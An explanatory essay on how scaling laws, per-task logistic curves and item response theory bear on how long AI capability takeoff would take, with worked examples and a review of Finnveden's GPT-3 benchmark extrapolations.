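# What the shape of scaling-law curves implies about the speed of AI capability takeoff

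## What the curves measure and what takeoff speed means

AI capability takeoff is the transition from AI that can do a modest share of cognitive tasks to AI that can do nearly all of them. Forecasters' estimates of how long it will last range from a few months to more than a decade. Some of the evidence comes from curves that plot the performance of AI systems against the resources used to train them. As developers train with more computation and better methods, the success rate on any one task tends to rise from near zero to near 100% along a roughly S-shaped curve. The increase in resources needed to take AI from doing few tasks to doing most of them would be small if the curves for different tasks rise at about the same point, and much larger if they rise at widely scattered points.

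### Loss and scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and score it by its loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. That average is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

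In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a measure that rival developers could share. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40%. That rise looks tiny compared with the difference that anyone who used both models will remember.

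A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how loss falls as the runs get larger. An early one, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), made loss proportional to training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training uses) raised to the power of about −0.052. With an exponent that small, ten times the compute takes about 11% off the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a fuller version:

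L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training run. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. The fit supplies the five constants E, A, B, a and b. Researchers still use this form, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the same five constants.

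A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but over four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

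The formula describes a smooth curve that flattens out toward E, but the curve does not measure performance on any task. Loss also misses much of what makes current systems capable, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes the loss curve of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The omission can be large. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general capability scale as 127 and 149.

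### Effective compute

Training compute grows by multiplication, so researchers plot it on a logarithmic axis and measure its growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. An increase from 10^24 to 10^26 operations is two OOMs.

Developers also find better algorithms, which reach the same performance with less computation. Effective compute combines both kinds of progress by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer runs ten times as many operations as before, with algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute grows thirtyfold, or about 1.5 OOMs. Only one of those OOMs comes from the extra operations.

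### Task curves

To say anything about abilities, researchers plot success on a single task or benchmark (a standard set of test problems) against compute, loss, calendar time or a rating of the model's general ability. Some use the time a task takes a skilled person, from which they derive a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The curve they most often fit is the logistic:

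P = 1/(1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

P is the chance of success and x is the position on the horizontal axis, for instance the logarithm of effective compute. The midpoint m is the value of x at which P reaches 50%, and it marks when the ability arrives. The slope k determines how abruptly it arrives. Going from 10% to 90% success takes 4.4/k units of x, so if x counts orders of magnitude, a task with k = 2 needs 2.2 of them and a task with k = 10 needs 0.44. Analysts often work with the log-odds, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), which turns the S-shaped curve into the straight line k(x − m).

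Real tasks follow this curve only approximately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate logistic curve from loss to accuracy for each of 66 tasks, with two extra constants to allow for lucky guessing and a ceiling below 100%. Even given the true loss, the curves missed the actual accuracy by 3.56 percentage points on average. A small neural network, given the early scores from each run and a finer breakdown of the loss, missed by 1.99. Some tasks level off and a few get worse with scale, and no choice of k and m will reproduce a curve that rises and then falls. An average miss of a few points matters little for mapping where abilities lie over several OOMs, but it matters more for measuring a task's exact slope.

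Hu and colleagues gave every task its own constants. A forecaster can instead use shared parameters, which are forced to be the same across tasks. If all tasks share k, their S-curves have the same shape, and each is shifted left or right to its task's own m. In log-odds the curves become parallel lines, so the difference in difficulty between two tasks is the same for every model. Forecasters can also share a model's ability across benchmarks, so that a single value of x has to account for all of the model's results. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.2 Pro scores about 155.

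In both cases each task keeps its own midpoint, so "shared" does not mean "simultaneous". A fit with a common slope does not assume that the midpoints are close together, and tasks can be spread across the whole scale even when each model has a single ability score.

The scaling law does not give the midpoints either. In OpenAI's data, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. That loss looks something like a midpoint, but OpenAI could identify it only once it had the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to the chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the loss axis. His remark appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. It is hard to verify that nobody predicted this, but one can know the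 five constants of a scaling law to several decimal places and still have no idea at what loss a model will prove theorems.

### Capability takeoff

Measuring how long takeoff lasts requires defining its start and end. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines capability takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate 100%.

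A timeline gives the date when AI reaches some level of capability, while takeoff speed is how quickly it approaches that level. Two forecasters could both expect AI to do all tasks in 2035, while one expects it to take eight years to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them and the other expects eight months.

The definition also leaves out adoption, since it counts tasks that AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone has automated them. The gap between capability and adoption may be wide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labor, which requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Changes of wording can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, so the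 69-year difference should not be taken literally, but shifts of that size are far too small to explain it. Davidson's own guesses also suggest a gap, though a shorter one. In a blog post about a draft of the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected about three years for capability and about ten for businesses and governments to put AI to work in nearly all tasks, assuming that the AI does what people intend. Davidson attributed the difference to the usual delays in adopting technology, resistance from workers who stand to lose their jobs, and caution about handing over decisions.

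Takeoff, as measured here, also ends before superintelligence, which is AI that greatly surpasses people at practically every cognitive task. Davidson counts the step from human-level AI to superintelligence separately and guesses that it would take less than a year, because by then AI could supply a vast amount of labor for AI research.

The textbook chapter *Takeoff* notes that people often use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably, and it distinguishes the two. Speed is how much capability rises in a given time. Continuity is whether it rises smoothly or jumps away from its earlier trend. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In the post, Davidson gives about a 15% probability to a takeoff of under a year even if progress never jumps. Evidence that AI improves smoothly is therefore evidence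 against only one kind of fast takeoff, the kind that involves a jump.

### Distance divided by speed

Davidson's framework turns takeoff into a journey along the effective-compute axis. AI that can do 20% of tasks requires a certain amount of effective compute to train, and AI that can do 100% requires more; Davidson calls the ratio the effective FLOP gap, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation. Measured in OOMs, that ratio becomes a distance, and

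takeoff time ≈ distance in OOMs ÷ average speed in OOMs per year.

A distance of three OOMs takes three years at one OOM a year and one year at three OOMs a year. The relation is approximate, partly because it uses an average speed. The actual speed may change during the crossing, and AI that can already do a large share of tasks may help with the research that determines that speed.

The distance is short if the midpoints of the curves for economically important tasks lie within one order of magnitude of each other, and long if they span six. The curves are little help in estimating the speed, which depends on how much developers spend, how many chips exist and how quickly researchers improve the algorithms.

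Estimates of algorithmic progress alone differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that agree on efficiency gains of roughly three to four times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at 16 to 60 times by tracking the least compute with which any model has matched a given capability score. Better algorithms take about two years to add one OOM of effective compute at three times a year, and less than seven months at 60 times. The higher figure describes how fast the compute needed to reach a capability level falls once someone has tried for it, and it may overstate progress at the frontier. Still, this disagreement alone could lead two forecasters who agree on every task curve to differ by a factor of three or more on the length of takeoff.

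OpenAI's loss record shows how much the speed of improvement can change within a few years. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76, where the mathematical results began, would take almost seven years at the old pace and about a year at the new one. A plot of mathematical success against loss would look identical in both cases. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI scaling, worries that the acceleration is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but grants that OpenAI's test set is small.

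### How abruptly, and how far apart

The phrase "abilities arrive together" can mean that each ability appears suddenly, or that different abilities appear at nearly the same point. The first depends on how steep each ability's curve is and the second on how close the curves' midpoints are, and neither implies the other.

In one hypothetical world, every task has a slope of 10 per OOM, and the midpoints are spread evenly over six OOMs. Success on each task climbs from 10% to 90% in less than half an OOM, which startles the people who work on that task. But the tasks reach their midpoints one after another, so at one OOM a year, AI takes almost five years to go from passing the 50% mark on 20% of the tasks to passing it on all of them. In a second world, every task has a slope of 1 per OOM, and all the midpoints fall within half an OOM. At the same rate of one OOM a year, success on each task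 takes more than four years to climb from 10% to 90%, which surprises no one watching the scores. Yet AI passes the 50% mark on all the tasks within a six-month period. By the definition above, takeoff is much faster in the second world.

The slope of the curves affects the length of takeoff only if it differs between tasks. Suppose a task counts as done when AI succeeds 90% of the time. A logistic curve with midpoint m and slope k reaches 90% at x = m + 2.2/k. If every task has the same k, the 2.2/k term delays the start and finish of takeoff equally, so the length of takeoff is just the difference between the first and last midpoints. If slopes vary, tasks with gentle slopes can stretch out a takeoff even when all the midpoints coincide, because AI reaches 90% at 0.22 OOMs past the midpoint on a task with k = 10, but at 2.2 OOMs past it on a task with k = 1. This effect grows as the standard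 of reliability gets stricter.

Setting the endpoint at 100% also gives the hardest tasks a great deal of weight, because takeoff by this definition lasts until AI can do all of them. Benchmarks that leave out the hardest work people do for a living will make that endpoint look closer than it is, even if the curves fit well.

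## Theory: how many task curves combine into one

Most charts of AI progress show an average over many tasks. If the tasks' curves have different midpoints, the average climbs more gradually than the curve for a typical task, and a short calculation gives the size of the effect.

### The width of an average

Take n tasks that share a slope k and have midpoints m₁ to mₙ. When AI stands at position x, its average success rate is

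A(x) = (1/n) × Σ 1/(1 + exp(−k(x − mᵢ)))

where Σ means adding up the terms for all n tasks. To find the width of this curve, imagine that an attempt at task i succeeds whenever x is greater than mᵢ + e, where e is luck, which varies at random from one attempt to the next. If e follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the chance of success is exactly the task's logistic curve. Now pick the task at random too, and call its midpoint M. The chance of success becomes A(x), so A(x) is the probability that M + e is less than x. Because the tasks share a slope, luck has the same distribution on all of them. M and e are therefore independent, and their variances add:

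(spread of the average)² = (spread of one task)² + (spread of the midpoints)²

Spread here means standard deviation, which for one task is π/(k√3), or about 1.8/k. The equation is exact for standard deviation and approximate for the distance from 20% to 80% success, which is easier to read off a chart.

Suppose each task takes one OOM of effective compute to go from 20% to 80% success. That makes k about 2.8 and the spread of one task about 0.65 OOMs. If the midpoints follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOMs, the average has a spread of √(0.65² + 0.5²), or 0.82 OOMs, and takes about 1.3 OOMs to go from 20% to 80%. If the midpoints have a standard deviation of 2 OOMs, the average takes about 3.5. Dividing by the speed of travel turns these distances into years:

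| Standard deviation of midpoints | Average success, 20% to 80% | Time at 0.5 OOMs a year | Time at 2 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs | 2.7 years | 0.7 years |
| 2 OOMs | 3.5 OOMs | 7.1 years | 1.8 years |

Speed matters at least as much as shape in this table. Quadrupling the speed cuts all the times to a quarter, while quadrupling the scatter of the midpoints multiplies them by only 2.6. Scattered tasks therefore take less time at the higher speed (1.8 years) than bunched tasks do at the lower speed (2.7 years).

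Because the spreads add as squares, the larger one dominates. In the scattered case, replacing every task curve with a vertical step, so that AI goes from 0% to 100% on each task instantly, would shorten the average's climb only from 3.5 OOMs to 3.4. When the midpoints are far apart, the suddenness of gains on single tasks has little effect on the average.

Inferring the individual task curves from their average is much harder, because different sets of curves can produce almost the same average. A climb of 1.3 OOMs could come from tasks that each take one OOM and have somewhat scattered midpoints, or from tasks that each take 1.3 OOMs and have identical midpoints.

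*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, shows that average scores can rise smoothly even when scores on individual tasks do not. The team gave five AI agents 134 long tasks, including software projects, scientific problems and games, and tracked their scores over 12 hours of work. It measured progress against working time rather than training compute, but the mathematics of averaging is the same. Scores on individual tasks stayed flat for long periods and then jumped. One agent made 224 submissions while reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each agent's average score across all 134 tasks closely followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time, with an R² (the share of variation that the curve accounts for) of at least 0.997.

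The paper also derives the cost of scattered midpoints in another way. If success p on each task grows at the rate k × p(1 − p), as it does on a logistic curve, then the average p̄ grows at the rate

k × [p̄(1 − p̄) − the variance of p across tasks]

If every task is at 50%, the variance is zero and the average rises as fast as a single task would. If half the tasks are at 100% and the other half at zero, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.25, so the bracket is zero and the average stops rising until AI starts to improve on the harder half. *EdgeBench*'s proof that the average approaches a single logistic curve therefore has to assume that the tasks' midpoints and slopes are nearly the same.

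A cumulative normal curve fitted the same averages nearly as well as the logistic, with a typical error of 0.398 points on a 100-point scale, against 0.390. Very abrupt tasks with normally scattered midpoints would produce a cumulative normal curve, so the logistic's excellent fit is weak evidence that the midpoints coincided.

### When a task counts as done

In an average success rate, a task that AI completes half the time counts as half a task. A hundred such tasks produce the same average as fifty that AI always completes and fifty that it never does, though an employer would find the second case far more useful. Davidson's definition of takeoff counts tasks that AI can readily automate, so it needs some standard of reliability.

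Suppose a task counts as done when AI succeeds 95% of the time. In the worked example, AI reaches that standard 1.06 OOMs (2.9/k) past each task's midpoint. That is a delay of about two years at 0.5 OOMs a year, or six months at 2 OOMs a year. With a shared slope, the delay is the same for every task, so the distances between tasks do not change. The share of tasks done rises from 20% to 80% over 0.8 OOMs if the midpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5 OOMs, and over 3.4 OOMs if the standard deviation is 2 OOMs. Average success takes longer to rise from 20% to 80% in both cases, because it includes the gradual improvement on each task before it is done, which a count of finished tasks leaves out.

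Measurements of time horizons show the same pattern. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak notes that the evaluation group METR estimates GPT-5 could complete software tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes with 50% reliability, but only tasks of 26 minutes with 80% reliability. METR found about the same doubling time at both standards. If the horizons double every six months, the round figure Barak uses, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about 14 months.

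Using 100% as the endpoint is a much bigger problem. If the midpoints of 1,000 tasks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 OOMs, going from 20% of the tasks to 50% takes 1.7 OOMs. Going from 99% to 100% takes about 1.8 OOMs on average. At 0.5 OOMs a year, those last ten tasks would delay the end of takeoff by more than three and a half years, slightly longer than AI needed for the 300 tasks between 20% and 50%.

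Going from 20% to 100% takes about 8.2 OOMs. If the list grows to 10,000 tasks from the same distribution, the distance becomes 9.4 OOMs, even though AI hasn't changed, because the hardest task on a longer list is harder. The tail of the difficulty distribution also may not be normal, and a benchmark with a few hundred questions gives very little information about it.

Barak considers a different tail, in which the fraction of a job's tasks that take a person longer than time T shrinks in proportion to 1/T. If AI's time horizon doubles every six months, the share of tasks it cannot do then halves every six months. AI goes from doing half the tasks to 97% of them in two years, but it needs another two and a half years to reach 99.9%, and it never reaches 100%. Barak calls the assumption extremely aggressive because it considers only what AI can do and ignores how long adoption takes. It would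 also break with history, in which the share of tasks that machines perform has grown slowly and steadily, by a single-digit percentage a year. Even under this assumption, a takeoff that most people would call fast would never be complete by the strict definition.

Setting the finish line at 90% or 99% of tasks would give a more stable number, but the remaining tasks may matter a great deal. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites economic work in which automating most tasks affects growth very differently from automating all of them, because the slowest steps hold back the rest. A takeoff forecast should probably give dates for several shares of tasks, so that readers can see how much of the total time comes from the last tasks.

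### Jobs that need many abilities

In *The shape of AGI* (2023), Barak used averaging to argue that AI would transform work gradually. Performance on a single benchmark sometimes stays at chance level and then climbs steeply, but even that climb typically takes a couple of orders of magnitude. A real job involves many abilities that can improve this way. Barak plotted five S-shaped curves with random midpoints alongside their average, which rises more slowly than the individual curves.

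The picture rests on Barak's view that no single number measures the ability to do a job. Chess skill, by contrast, fits on one scale, so a program that plays like a novice will soon play like a champion. A model that does a job "half as well as a person" will probably be better than people at some parts of the work and hopeless at others, and making it larger will improve those parts by different amounts. GPT-4, for example, scored well on college-level exams but lost at tic-tac-toe and failed to detect that it had lost.

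The arithmetic is right, but the size of the effect depends on how far apart the five midpoints are. In the worked example, midpoints with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOMs make the average curve only a third wider than a single task's curve. Barak offers the random curves as a simplified illustration, so they cannot show that the abilities in real jobs are more spread out than in the worked example. The tic-tac-toe example suggests that they are, at least for GPT-4, but it doesn't measure the spread in OOMs.

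Averaging over many abilities within each job also narrows the differences between jobs. Suppose every job draws ten abilities at random from a pool whose midpoints have a standard deviation of 2 OOMs. Progress on each job is slow because each contains some early abilities and some late ones. But the mixture is similar across jobs, so their average midpoints have a standard deviation of only 2/√10, or 0.63 OOMs. AI would become half-competent at nearly all jobs at around the same time. Each profession would change gradually, but workers would have few less affected jobs to move to.

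The speed of takeoff also depends on how fast compute grows. Barak assumed in 2023 that the compute available for a given, very large investment would grow tenfold every 5 to 10 years. At that rate, the average in the bunched case would take about 7 to 13 years to rise from 20% to 80%. Barak's 2025 post cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train models doubles every six months, or about 0.6 OOMs a year, at which rate the same rise would take just over two years. The two growth rates measure different things, since the second includes growth in developers' budgets. Still, even if the curves in the 2023 cartoon are accurate, its conclusion about pace could be off by a factor of three to six.

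### Bottlenecks

In an average, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, but in much real work it can't. For example, a brilliant legal argument is no use if the lawyer files it in the wrong court. A bottleneck argument about takeoff starts from work of this kind.

The argument came up in 2021 in the comments on *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*. Paul Christiano expected AI to become more useful in small steps, and Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump was more likely. A commenter, RomanS, reported early results from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 text tasks. The aggregate score had grown roughly with the logarithm of model size up to 10^10 parameters and then much faster, and on some tasks scores had jumped from near zero to almost human level. RomanS imagined an explosive takeoff starting when someone doubled the size of a model that was still bad at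 most things.

Another commenter, ESRogs, replied that acting in the world takes many skills. When AI suddenly improves on one task, another task becomes the bottleneck. Unless AI suddenly improves on all the tasks at once, its overall ability grows more smoothly than its performance on individual tasks, though it could still grow very fast.

In the terms of the worked example, a job with bottlenecks arrives at the latest of its tasks' midpoints. Suppose again that each job needs ten tasks and that the midpoints are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 OOMs. The typical job then arrives 3 OOMs after the typical task. This delay supports ESRogs's view, since a leap on any one task usually completes no jobs. But bottlenecks also compress the effects of AI, because jobs arrive closer together than tasks do. AI goes from doing 20% of tasks to doing 80% over 3.4 OOMs, but from 20% of jobs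 to 80% over only 1.9.

*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* adapts a simple model from the economist Benjamin Jones that has the same late surge. If AI does 90% of the work at unlimited speed and people do the rest at their old pace, output can rise at most tenfold. At 99%, the limit is a hundredfold. Going from 90% to 99% therefore raises the limit tenfold, as much as automating the first 90% did. Anyone who predicts a slow start because of bottlenecks should also expect faster growth as AI takes over the last tasks.

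One objection to the bottleneck argument is that a single general ability may improve performance on all tasks at once. ESRogs conceded part of this, writing that the success of transformers (the design behind current language models) and of scaling laws suggested that simple changes could improve performance on a wide variety of tasks. Yudkowsky's favorite precedent is human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain eventually made possible everything from farming to nuclear physics. Christiano answered that evolution lacks important features of research and development, including people who think ahead.

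A general ability means that the same x appears in every task's curve, as the worked example already assumes, but this alone does not make AI master the tasks at the same time. When x rises by half an OOM, AI gets half an OOM closer to every midpoint, and the midpoints stay as spread out as before. For AI to master many tasks at once, either their midpoints must be close together or x must jump by an amount comparable to their spread. Yudkowsky reads evolution as evidence for such a jump, so his argument is more about how fast x rises than about the shape of the curves.

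The other objection is that a few tasks may matter more than all the rest. One commenter in the same thread suggested that the decisive change might come when a model learns to teach itself, so that developers' training runs no longer limit what it can do. If one ability matters that much, the date of takeoff depends on the midpoint of that ability's curve, and an equally weighted average over a thousand tasks would barely change when the ability arrived. AI research is the obvious candidate, though it too consists of many tasks, and slow progress on one can delay the others.

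Tasks also differ in economic importance. Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which it does not. In Restrepo's model, AI can do every job, and the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. The long tail before 100% may therefore be the most important part of the curve if the last tasks AI learns are bottlenecks, but it has little economic importance if they are supplementary. The curve's shape doesn't show which case applies, because it doesn't show which tasks depend on which.

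### What a shared slope assumes

The worked example gave all tasks the same slope for convenience. Forecasters often do the same when they fit real data, using methods that statisticians developed for human exams. Item response theory treats each AI model as a test-taker and each question or task as an item. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, which *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) sets out for AI benchmarks, every test-taker has one ability θ, every item has one difficulty b, and

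log-odds of success = θ − b

The difficulty b is the midpoint of the item's curve on the ability scale. The two-parameter model adds a slope a for each item:

log-odds of success = a(θ − b)

The Rasch model is practical because it gives every question the same slope. The tutorial *Using Item Response Theory Models in Scaling Severity Scores in Alcohol Research* explains that a test-taker's number of correct answers then contains all the information about ability, which is not true when the slopes differ. *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data*, a study of the international school tests, found that researchers seem to choose between equal and varying slopes more from preference and historical habit than from fit. It adds that there is also a principled case for equal slopes, because they give every question equal weight. A shared slope in a published fit therefore doesn't show that anyone found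 the slopes to be equal.

The Rasch model's curves are parallel in log-odds, so they never cross, and the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every AI model. If summarizing a contract is easier than proving a theorem for a weak model, it is also easier for a strong one.

Task curves with unequal slopes can cross. Suppose task A has slope 1 and difficulty 0, and task B has slope 3 and difficulty 1. A model with ability 1 succeeds 73% of the time on A and 50% on B. A model with ability 2 succeeds 88% of the time on A and 95% on B. As ability rises, models reach 50% success on A before B, but they reach 95% success on B before A. A forecaster who assumed equal slopes would miss this reversal.

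The Rasch model fits both worlds in the worked example exactly, including the scattered one, where the average takes 3.5 OOMs to climb. A good fit with one ability and one slope is therefore not evidence that abilities arrive together. The relevant evidence is the spread of the fitted difficulties, which would have a standard deviation of 1.4 log-odds units in the bunched world and 5.5 in the scattered one. To convert those units into OOMs, and then into years, the forecaster also needs to know how quickly θ rises with effective compute.

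Separately, the assumption of a single ability can fail, because two AI models with similar overall scores may do well on different groups of questions. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* handles this by placing models and questions on a two-dimensional map, where the distance between a model and a question affects the chance of success. If the newest models do well on different questions from older ones, one fixed list of midpoints will not describe what both can do.

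### Testing the assumption

The natural test is to fit the data twice, once with shared slopes and once with free ones. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits three models to each of 53 sets of language-model answers: the Rasch model (shared slopes), the two-parameter model (free slopes) and a version that allows for lucky guesses.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of equal slopes among these studies, using answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Within every benchmark the slopes varied by roughly a factor of ten, and statistical tests rejected a shared slope on all eight. A single ability also fit the data poorly, with one factor explaining 47% of the variation in the models' abilities across the benchmarks and three explaining 77%.

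These benchmarks mostly measure whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A model can get better at refusing by getting worse at answering, which is rarely true of skills such as algebra and programming. The 47% is therefore weak evidence about how many dimensions cognitive ability has. The variation in slopes may carry over better, since it appeared even within single benchmarks, but someone would have to check it on tasks that resemble paid work.

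But free slopes give the fit many more numbers to adjust, so it will match the data at hand better even if the true slopes are equal. The paper splits its language models into two halves and fits each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in the first half kept only 28% of that steepness in the second. Adding a statistical penalty for extreme slopes raised the figure to 68%. Many forecasters have only a dozen or two AI models to work with, not 192, so their steepest curves deserve even more suspicion.

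For this reason the comparison should use held-out data, meaning results used in neither fit. Holding out a random sample of answers would be too easy a test of forecasting, because most of them would come from models of middling ability, and the data would include many models slightly weaker and slightly stronger than these. A harder test is to fit both versions only to older AI models, estimate each newer model's ability from half of the tasks, predict its success on the other half, and check which version gave higher probabilities to the actual results.

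One model's small advantage over another may be noise. *Modeling person guessing as a random effect* compares two exam models by their expected accuracy on unseen answers and treats a difference as meaningful only if it exceeds about twice its standard error. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (Domingue, Rahal and colleagues, 2025) offers a measure of how much better one model predicts yes-or-no outcomes than another.

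If the shared slope predicts the newer models' results as well as separate slopes for each task do, the fitted midpoints give the spacing of the tasks at any standard of reliability. If separate slopes predict better, the spacing depends on the standard, because a task with midpoint b and slope a reaches 95% success at b + 2.9/a on the ability scale. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will do a task reliably then has to estimate both numbers for that task. On the hardest tasks, current models may succeed too rarely for the slope to be estimated.

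## Extrapolating benchmark scores from pretraining

A forecaster can estimate midpoints only for tasks that models have already attempted. In 2020, Lukas Finnveden used GPT-3's published benchmark results to estimate how much more compute similar models would need to score close to the maximum on each benchmark. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2023) collects that forecast and two follow-ups that check it against newer models.

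### The forecast from GPT-3

OpenAI had trained eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3, and tested them on dozens of benchmarks in 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Finnveden used the "few-shot" scores, which come from tests where the model sees a handful of solved examples before each question.

Finnveden first put the scores on a common scale, with chance at 0% and the best achievable score at 100%. On a four-choice test, guessing earns 25%, so if the best achievable score is 95%, a model that scores 60% counts as (60 − 25)/(95 − 25) = 50%. The maximum was partly guesswork. Finnveden set it about 5% above the human score where one existed, and simply picked a figure for translation.

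Finnveden plotted the scores against loss rather than model size, assuming that two models that predict text equally well also do equally well on benchmarks, whatever their size. All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, which is a lot for the small ones, so a plot against size would have understated the benefit of scaling up. Finnveden then fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to each category's scores. The S-curve is more plausible near the maximum score, where progress has to slow down, but points from its lower half are a poor guide to where it will bend.

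To turn loss into compute, Finnveden took the 2020 scaling law and worked out the cheapest combination of parameters N and tokens D for each loss L:

N ≈ 1.35 × 10^14 / L^13.2

D ≈ 4.24 × 10^13 / L^9.71

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the compute needed to reach a loss of L is roughly 3.4 × 10^28 / L^22.9, and ten times the compute lowers the loss by a little under 10%. The 2020 paper also had a formula relating compute directly to loss, which gives a drop of 11% for the same increase. Finnveden avoided it for long extrapolations because, above about a trillion parameters, it predicts reaching a given loss with less compute than a single pass through the necessary data would require.

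Scores in most categories started and finished at similar levels and rose at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters, and ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote specifically to fool language models. Scores on these three barely changed until the largest models. Finnveden's explanation was that arithmetic and unscrambling are narrow tasks with a trick, and a model that finds the trick gets most questions right. GPT-3 reads text in chunks of several characters, so the trick may have been working out which digits or letters each chunk contains, which has little to do with arithmetic.

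These exceptions had a surprisingly large effect on the overall trend. OpenAI's average across benchmarks curved sharply upward at the end, but ten of the benchmarks were arithmetic tests. When Finnveden gave each category equal weight, most of the acceleration disappeared.

On the extended curves, performance nears its maximum at least three OOMs of compute beyond GPT-3, and more likely five or six. Finnveden thought models at that level could automate a lot of customer service, research assistance and routine programming, but probably not most economic activity. About four OOMs separated the first category to be solved from the last, and Davidson later used this spread as evidence about the effective FLOP gap.

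Four OOMs is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. Researchers publish benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, and Finnveden gave this as part of the reason the categories looked so alike. This selection leaves out the easiest and hardest work, so it probably understates the spread across all cognitive tasks. But the designers of several benchmarks also removed every question that an existing model could answer. The last benchmarks that models solve may therefore consist of puzzles that seldom come up in ordinary work, which would overstate the spread.

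### How the forecast fared

Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, was the first test of the extrapolation. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden added PaLM's scores to the old chart, and their average landed on the curve fitted only to OpenAI's eight models. By contrast, the LessWrong entry *PaLM* (2022) reports that Google claimed the model's capabilities jumped discontinuously with scale. PaLM was above the curve on SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, on it for common sense and reading, and below it on sentence completion, factual questions and puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

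PaLM-2 showed much the same pattern in 2023, although Finnveden had to infer its compute from a press leak and could only place it between 3.9 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations. For GPT-4, OpenAI reported only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. The average was again on the curve, although GPT-4 did better than forecast on grade-school science, worse on pronoun puzzles and on reading passages that require arithmetic, and about as forecast on everyday events.

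That is a good record for curves fitted to eight models, but it somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. The curves assumed 2020 algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the two years between GPT-3 and PaLM added almost one OOM of effective compute, so a model that only matched the old curve may have been up to an OOM behind it once that progress is counted. Finnveden made the same point less precisely, and added that the weights in the average were arbitrary and that several of the benchmarks were nearly solved, which limited how far the forecasts could miss.

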